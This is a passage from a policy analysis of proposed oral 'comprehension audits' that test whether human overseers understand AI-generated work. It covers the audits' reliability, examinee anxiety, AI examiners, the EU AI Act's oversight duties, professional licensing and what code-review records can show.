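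Fixed questions and marking schemes make oral examinations considerably more reliable. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) describes Tutton and Glasgow's study of anatomy examinations. Reliability was between 0.7 and 0.8 when examiners used a structured rating procedure, and between 0.3 and 0.4 when they didn't.

This is a problem for the audit, which depends on follow-up questions. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, notes that follow-up questions differ between examiners even when the opening questions are the same. The auditors can settle part of the questioning in advance. In the crashed-runs audit, they could decide to ask about both causes of the crashes and agree on the right answers, while staying free to probe anything unclear.

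The same guide reports that examiners find it easier to identify excellent candidates than to tell poor candidates from average ones. A comprehension audit has to make the harder distinction, because its pass mark separates inadequate understanding from minimally acceptable understanding.

One quality of a candidate can also affect the examiner's view of the others. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers Germany, Austria and Switzerland, describes this as the *halo effect*. First and last impressions can also count for too much. An examiner may mark a lead engineer more leniently on the statistics if the engineer opens with a confident tour of the software. The remedies are more questions, more time and several examiners who mark independently.

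In the proposed trial, two auditors would grade separately, and Bodkin and colleagues would count 90% agreement as a success. That target is too easy if nearly everyone passes. Two auditors who each passed 95% of teams at random would agree about 90% of the time. The trial should use a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

Reliable results also require several cases. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that six to ten cases or examiners were needed for a reliability of 0.8. One audit covers one contribution, so it may justify halting that release but is weak evidence of how well the same people understand their other work.

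### Fluency, nerves and language

Some of the disagreement is about how candidates speak. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, is concerned that universities replacing essays with oral examinations will mark fluency and penalise students who stammer. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities may reward "the gift of the gab" without teaching students to speak. In an examination of overseers, differences in marks caused by fluency don't reflect the ability being tested, unless the job includes explaining work aloud.

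Oral examinations also make people more nervous than written ones. *Test anxiety in medical school is unrelated to academic performance* (Hahn, Kropp and colleagues, 2017) followed 48 German medical students. On a scale from 20 to 80, their average anxiety was 51 just before a written examination and 63 just before an oral one. The students learned the exact time of the oral examination only 30 minutes ahead, so the short notice may explain part of the difference. The comprehension audit would also give short notice.

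The oral examination was only pass or fail, and Hahn and colleagues compared anxiety with marks from the written examination and the previous term. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that nerves do no harm in oral examinations, although the paper's title suggests this. *Mathematics Anxiety and Statistics Anxiety* cites a study by Diaz and colleagues that found stronger effects of anxiety in oral examinations than in written ones. Familiarity seems to help, so a practice audit without consequences would be worthwhile. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports that stress fell after students' first oral examination in computing courses with hundreds of students.

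Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to make allowances for anxiety, disability and limited fluency, to give people time, and to repeat answers back to check them. These measures are sensible, but the plan also tells auditors to weigh the effort an answer takes against the difficulty of the question. Someone who stammers, or who is translating in their head, may need visible effort to answer an easy question. Auditors should drop that criterion and let people type their answers on a supervised computer if they prefer. They also have to be careful not to supply the answer when repeating it back. If the auditor says, "So you mean the crashes might count as errors?", the overseer only has to say yes.

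### Universities and AI examiners

Universities are turning to oral examinations for much the same reason as Bodkin and colleagues. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports on a mathematical economics course at Brown University where the average midterm score had ranged from the 60s to the 80s but was 96 when students took the examination at home. *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes one response, and *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that some American professors are also adopting oral examinations. Wright and Ji write that England's university regulator has called for assessment that stands up better to AI.

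The obstacle to oral examination is staff time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites an introductory computing course in which 21 staff took about 180 hours to give 628 students two five-minute oral examinations each. Some universities have therefore had AI conduct the examinations.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a system that has examined 73 students at New York University. Many students had handed in good written work but couldn't explain a single decision in it when questioned in class. In the examination, a voice agent asks about the student's own project and then about a case from the course. Three AI models grade the transcript separately, then revise their grades after reading one another's grades and reasons. Grading costs less than a dollar per student.

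In autumn 2025, all three models gave the same score on 29% of the items before the revision and 74% after it. In spring 2026, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. But graders who have read one another's arguments are no longer independent, and they can agree on a wrong score. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge this, though they think the models changed their scores because of evidence in the transcripts. The discussion didn't remove all bias either. In the autumn, the scores from Google's Gemini were 3.3 points out of 20 higher than Claude's before the revision and 1.1 points higher after it.

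Sarne and colleagues used AI to examine 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students could use AI to write their programs. They then had 16 minutes in a recorded room to type answers to three questions about particular lines of their code. Almost all the programs passed their automated tests, so those scores hardly distinguished between students. The examination scores had no clear relation to code quality (a correlation of −0.07) but correlated 0.42 with students' average grades across their degree.

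One would expect this pattern if AI had evened out the quality of the programs while the examination still measured something about the students. It doesn't show that the examination measured whether they understood their own code, because the code was on the screen and a strong student may be able to explain code they have barely read. Typing removes the effect of accent and stammering but still favours people who write well. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared the AI's grades with those of human examiners.

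The AI models cost $1.37 or less per sitting, so an organisation could examine every overseer every month. But an AI examiner may miss the same errors as the AI that did the work, and give full marks to an overseer who sees nothing wrong with dropping crashed runs. AI examiners are suitable for practice and for deciding whom to examine more closely, but a person who has studied the work should conduct any audit that can halt a release.

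### Cramming after the notice

A team that hears about an audit can start studying. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice, an agenda the team hasn't seen and freedom to ask follow-up questions make cramming difficult. These measures should work against people who memorise answers, but less well against people who learn the material, because an overseer can come to understand missing data in an afternoon with an AI assistant. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how short the notice should be.

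Whether such late understanding should count depends on what the audit is for. The plan grades what the team understood when it approved the work, which is right for estimating how often people approve work they don't understand. Suppose a company finishes 400 contributions in three months and nobody understands 100 of them. Seventeen random audits will reach about four of those 100. If the four teams study overnight and pass, the results will look excellent even though nobody understands the other 96.

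Halting a release is also meant to keep people from relying on work that nobody understands. Once somebody understands the work and has checked it, a longer halt achieves little. The auditors could record a failure for the time of approval but lift the halt as soon as the team shows that it understands the work now. For the crashed runs, the team would have to explain why missing runs matter, find out why these runs crashed, and decide again whether to switch.

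Keeping the results separate would also make it easier for contributors to be honest about when they understood something. Under the present plan, admitting "I worked that out last night" may halt a release, and a contributor may avoid that by keeping quiet.

An overseer who understood an analysis in March may struggle to explain it in June, and the auditor can't easily tell whether they forgot it or never understood it. Auditing soon after the overseer approves the analysis would help, as would notes the overseer made at the time.

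### Hidden help in the meeting

The auditors may fail a team if they see signs that someone is using AI to answer. But a person who looks away, pauses and then speaks in complete sentences may be reading from a screen or only thinking, so auditors who act on these signs will fail some teams wrongly. Svrluga mentions innocent-looking calculators with cameras in them. Follow-up questions offer little protection if the AI assistant can hear them.

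The rules let contributors use an AI assistant to find and display their work, which leaves a simpler way to cheat. If a contributor asks the assistant to show how the program handles crashed runs, it may display an explanation along with the code. The better protection is for auditors to hold the meeting in person and provide a computer with the code, the logs and an ordinary search function, but no assistant. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had students record themselves by webcam, which is cheaper, but a camera pointed at someone's face may not show a second screen.

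### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who halts a release may lose the company's business or not be allowed back. Bodkin and colleagues would ban conflicts of interest, rotate auditors, have a board oversee them and, ideally, prevent the company from choosing its own auditor. They concede that the organisations able to do this work have few potential clients and mostly rely on those clients' voluntary cooperation. Their proposals therefore depend on rules that governments have not yet made.

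Current arrangements fall well short of it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the independence of the outside evaluators with whom Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo Research did win the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders can at least learn what its staff could not examine.

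The review board could also test the auditors by sending them a few people who took no part in a contribution but have studied the AI's summary for a day, without telling the auditors who they are. Auditors who pass these people are too lenient or too easily impressed. Repeating the test would also provide an estimate of the share of relaying teams that an audit catches, which is missing from the sampling table.

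### Blaming the person who couldn't answer

Audits could make scapegoats of engineers who had no time to understand what their managers told them to ship. Bodkin and colleagues respond that the team answers collectively, that results must not affect anyone's performance review, and that an executive is responsible for fixing a failure. The last of these is the most convincing, because executives can reduce how much work each person approves.

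The ban on retaliation is harder to enforce. If a release stops because one engineer couldn't explain the crashed runs, colleagues will know who it was, even if the performance review doesn't mention it. Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make people check AI's work more carefully, citing an experiment in which people did so when they felt accountable. That effect may be weaker if an audit has no personal consequences, though the whole team still has a reason to prepare because it wants to avoid a halt. The published report can reduce the harm by listing the questions that nobody could answer and leaving out the names of the people who tried.

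## Credentials, legal duties and review records as evidence

An oral audit takes about 45 hours of auditors' time, so organisations will want to rely on evidence they already have. An overseer may hold a degree in statistics, the employer may comply with the law, and the software probably logs who reviewed which work and for how long. Gathering this evidence takes less time than an examination, but none of it requires the overseer to answer a question.

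### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern what people who work with AI should know.

Article 14, as Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. They add that the article is vague about how much these people should understand. A company could provide clear displays and a good manual that the overseer never reads.

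According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls *deployers*, must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The article doesn't define "necessary competence", and *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists who is qualified to oversee AI among the questions that still need an answer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that is enough, although a chart that shows who is responsible for a decision doesn't show whether they could spot a bad one.

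Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* summarises a rule that at least two competent people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Requiring two people helps if they check separately, but not if both just accept the system's answer.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to all AI systems, whatever their risk. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened this duty in July 2026, on the grounds that it was unsuitable for some companies and a burden on small ones. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An employer that runs a suitable course can probably comply even if some attendees learn nothing.

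The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support their staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
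| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that overseers can understand | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent overseers | The same dates as Article 14 |

So in December 2026 only the weakest of the three duties applies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Even then, systems already in use will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

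None of the three articles requires overseers to demonstrate their competence. The closest thing to an examination is a new power of the EU's AI Office, which supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Its inspectors may ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers, and the office can impose daily penalties on a company that fails to give correct and complete answers. But the inspectors are looking for breaches of the law, and an employee who reads out an accurate explanation written by an AI would satisfy them. The guidelines that the Commission has to write on applying Articles 14 and 26 are a better opportunity, because they could define competence by what an overseer can do in a test.

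In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that current laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. Htin would have courts treat a deployer as negligent if its overseer is only a "warm body" with no real influence, or if it never trained operators for the system's failures. US rules on train control systems already require training on the limits of automation.

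Htin applies a formula from American negligence law, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose that testing an overseer costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of a $500,000 loss by one percentage point. The test reduces the expected loss by $5,000, so omitting it would be negligent. But nobody has measured how much such a test lowers the chance of a loss. Some overseers also can't do what the law expects of them, however well they train. Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to detect patterns in scans that no doctor can see. Even a doctor certified as competent can't check those patterns by looking at the scan.

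### Auditing commitments in the United States

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic also called for governments to require it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work. But if the companies agreed, evaluators with that access could conduct comprehension audits without a new system of inspection.

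Other forms of assurance have the same gap. Both companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To issue one, an auditor checks that the company has management processes, but not what its staff understand. The broadest audit proposal that Bodkin and colleagues found would let outside auditors interview staff about how those processes work in practice, but an engineer could describe the review process correctly without having understood what they reviewed.

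Banking regulators have more experience than most in checking how companies manage their models. But when American regulators revised their guidance in 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI because it was new and changing quickly.

### Licences that test people

Some industries examine the people in charge. American regulators have long required anyone who operates a nuclear reactor's controls to pass a written examination and an operating test. The written examination covers reactor physics, the plant's systems and its procedures. In the operating test, candidates deal with faults in a simulated control room and show that they can carry out tasks around the plant. Operators then take another operating test every year and another written examination at least every two years.

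Candidates for an American private pilot's certificate take a written test, then answer an examiner's questions and fly with the examiner. For each task, the Federal Aviation Administration's standards list the knowledge and skills candidates need and the risks they must consider. The examiner may close the throttle to see how a candidate handles a simulated engine failure. Private pilots must then complete a review with an instructor every two years, and airlines check their own pilots more often.

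Both systems also require recent practice. Reactor operators have to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licence active, and pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. A similar rule might require overseers to analyse some data without AI every quarter. This would address the worry that skills fade with disuse, though nobody knows whether a quarter is the right interval.

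These examinations are easier to set because people understand the machines. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 180 just after it shuts down, because fission products continue to decay. An operator who turns off the cooling at that point makes a serious mistake, and the simulator can show what would happen next. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such licences cover engineered systems whose principles are well understood, while the behaviour of AI systems is less well understood. The correct answers also stay valid for longer, because a reactor may run for decades, while a company may replace an AI model within months and each piece of research is new.

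Overseers need to know about much more than the inner workings of AI, which weakens the contrast. For example, the effect of missing runs on an error rate is as well understood as the heat a reactor produces after shutdown. An organisation could therefore license overseers in general skills, such as handling missing data, and examine their knowledge of particular work separately. Pilots, similarly, already need an additional qualification for each type of large aircraft.

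A university degree is weaker evidence than either licence. Its holder may have passed the last examination 20 years ago, and a recent graduate may have used an AI assistant to earn good marks on unsupervised coursework. Even a well-earned degree in statistics doesn't show whether its holder opened the log and saw that it listed 212 runs.

### What records of code review show

Records of an overseer's behaviour at least concern the work they approved. Bodkin and colleagues analysed such records for *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program. The records came from 224 organisations that develop AI and publish code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review it. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were in common use, with the nine months to June 2026. The study covered 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter.

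By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of proposed changes carried traces of AI, such as a line naming the tool. The share made with AI is probably higher, because some tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

Human review held up well on one measure. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of accepted changes that showed no traces of AI, much as in early 2024. The share for changes with such traces was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes. The clearest decline was among 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People had reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to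 about 40%.

Reviewers' comments fell much more. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI, and to 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention. Their monthly figures can also be used to calculate the average length of a reviewed change and the average number of comments on it.

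| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change. Comments per line fell mostly because the changes got longer, by 65% for those without traces of AI and by 111% for those with them. If the extra lines contain important logic, people are examining each line less closely. But the line count includes automatically generated files, which reviewers may have no reason to read. AI reviewers may also have caught simple mistakes before a person looked. These are public projects, so the figures may not reflect practice at the leading AI companies.

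Records of this kind have some value. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in code reviews helped predict how many faults appeared after release. But Bodkin and colleagues warn against treating steady figures as evidence of good comprehension or falling figures as proof of poor comprehension.

The invented team that misdescribed how its software treated unfinished runs illustrates this. A person had reviewed every change, the reviews had taken a normal amount of time, and the code had passed its automated tests. The auditors chose the team because its output had tripled while comments per line fell. The records led them to the right team, but they had to ask a follow-up question to discover what it didn't know.

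### Good figures without understanding

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that companies also track how precisely people specify work, how much they question the AI, how long they inspect its output, and how good their documentation is. Most of these measures would require access to people's conversations with AI agents, and most remain untried. Each can overstate or understate a person's understanding.

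| Record | How an overseer who doesn't understand can look good | How one who understands can look bad |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Leaves the analysis open while doing something else | Sees the missing runs within a minute |
| Number of comments | Corrects the labels on a chart | Leaves a single comment, asking about the 12 runs |
| Share of work rejected | Rejects analyses at random | Receives only sound analyses |
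| Questions put to the AI | Asks it what a careful reviewer would ask | Reads the log instead |
| Written notes | Has the AI write them | Makes the right decision but writes little down |

The share of work rejected is especially hard to interpret when bad work is rare. Suppose that 2% of analyses are bad and an overseer has approved 50 in a row. Even a perfect overseer would have a 36% chance of such a record, because that is the chance that none of the 50 was bad. For 200 approvals in a row the chance is about 2%, so that record would be a good reason to suspect the overseer. But this calculation requires knowing what share of analyses are bad, and an organisation that relies on its overseers to find bad analyses may not know that.

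A measure becomes less informative when people have a reason to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose that 80% of overseers who understand an analysis comment on it, as do 30% of those who don't. If half of all overseers understand the analysis, one who comments has a 73% chance of understanding it, up from 50%. Now suppose the company requires every overseer to leave at least one comment on each analysis, and they all do. A comment no longer distinguishes the two groups, and the company also loses the information it used to get from the absence of a comment.

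Some targets do direct harm. If an organisation expects overseers to reject ten of every 100 analyses and only two are bad, overseers must reject at least eight sound ones to comply. A minimum reading time would make experts wait after they had found the fault, and others would learn to leave the page open without reading it.

### Choosing whom to test

Records are more useful for deciding whom to test, because a misleading figure then leads to an unnecessary examination instead of a false certificate. Suppose a company finishes 400 contributions in a quarter and nobody understands 40 of them. Seventeen random audits would include about two of those 40, and would have an 83% chance of including at least one. Now suppose that 100 of the contributions are large changes with few comments, and that nobody understands 25 of these. Seventeen random audits from this group would include about four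 of those 25, and almost certainly at least one.

The flagged group's failure rate is 25%, compared with 10% for the whole company, so the group can't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out 15 contributions that nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some audits at random. They also suggest comparing the records with audit results to learn which measures predict a lack of understanding. If a measure proves useful, the company should keep it out of pay and promotion decisions, or staff will start trying to improve the figure itself.

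A review record can sometimes rule out one explanation for an approval. An overseer who approved a 3,000-line change two minutes after opening it can't have read it in that time, because they would have had to read 25 lines a second. They may have followed the work as it developed or relied on the AI's summary, and an examiner can find out which by asking them.

The content of an overseer's written comments is better evidence of understanding than their length. If the record shows that the overseer asked "Why does the log list 212 runs?" before approving the analysis, they knew about the missing runs before they heard of an audit. Such a record helps show when the overseer came to understand the work, which an oral examination does badly. An AI assistant could have suggested the question, though, so the auditor still has to ask the overseer which answers would have changed the decision.

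Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors cancel an audit if the records show that people were closely involved in the work. The auditors would have to explain why in a *screening report*, which can't be used to fail anyone. Skipping these audits saves time, but it gives teams a reason to have an AI write the comments and notes that auditors look for. To limit this problem, the plan requires auditors to carry out every randomly chosen audit, however good the team's records look.
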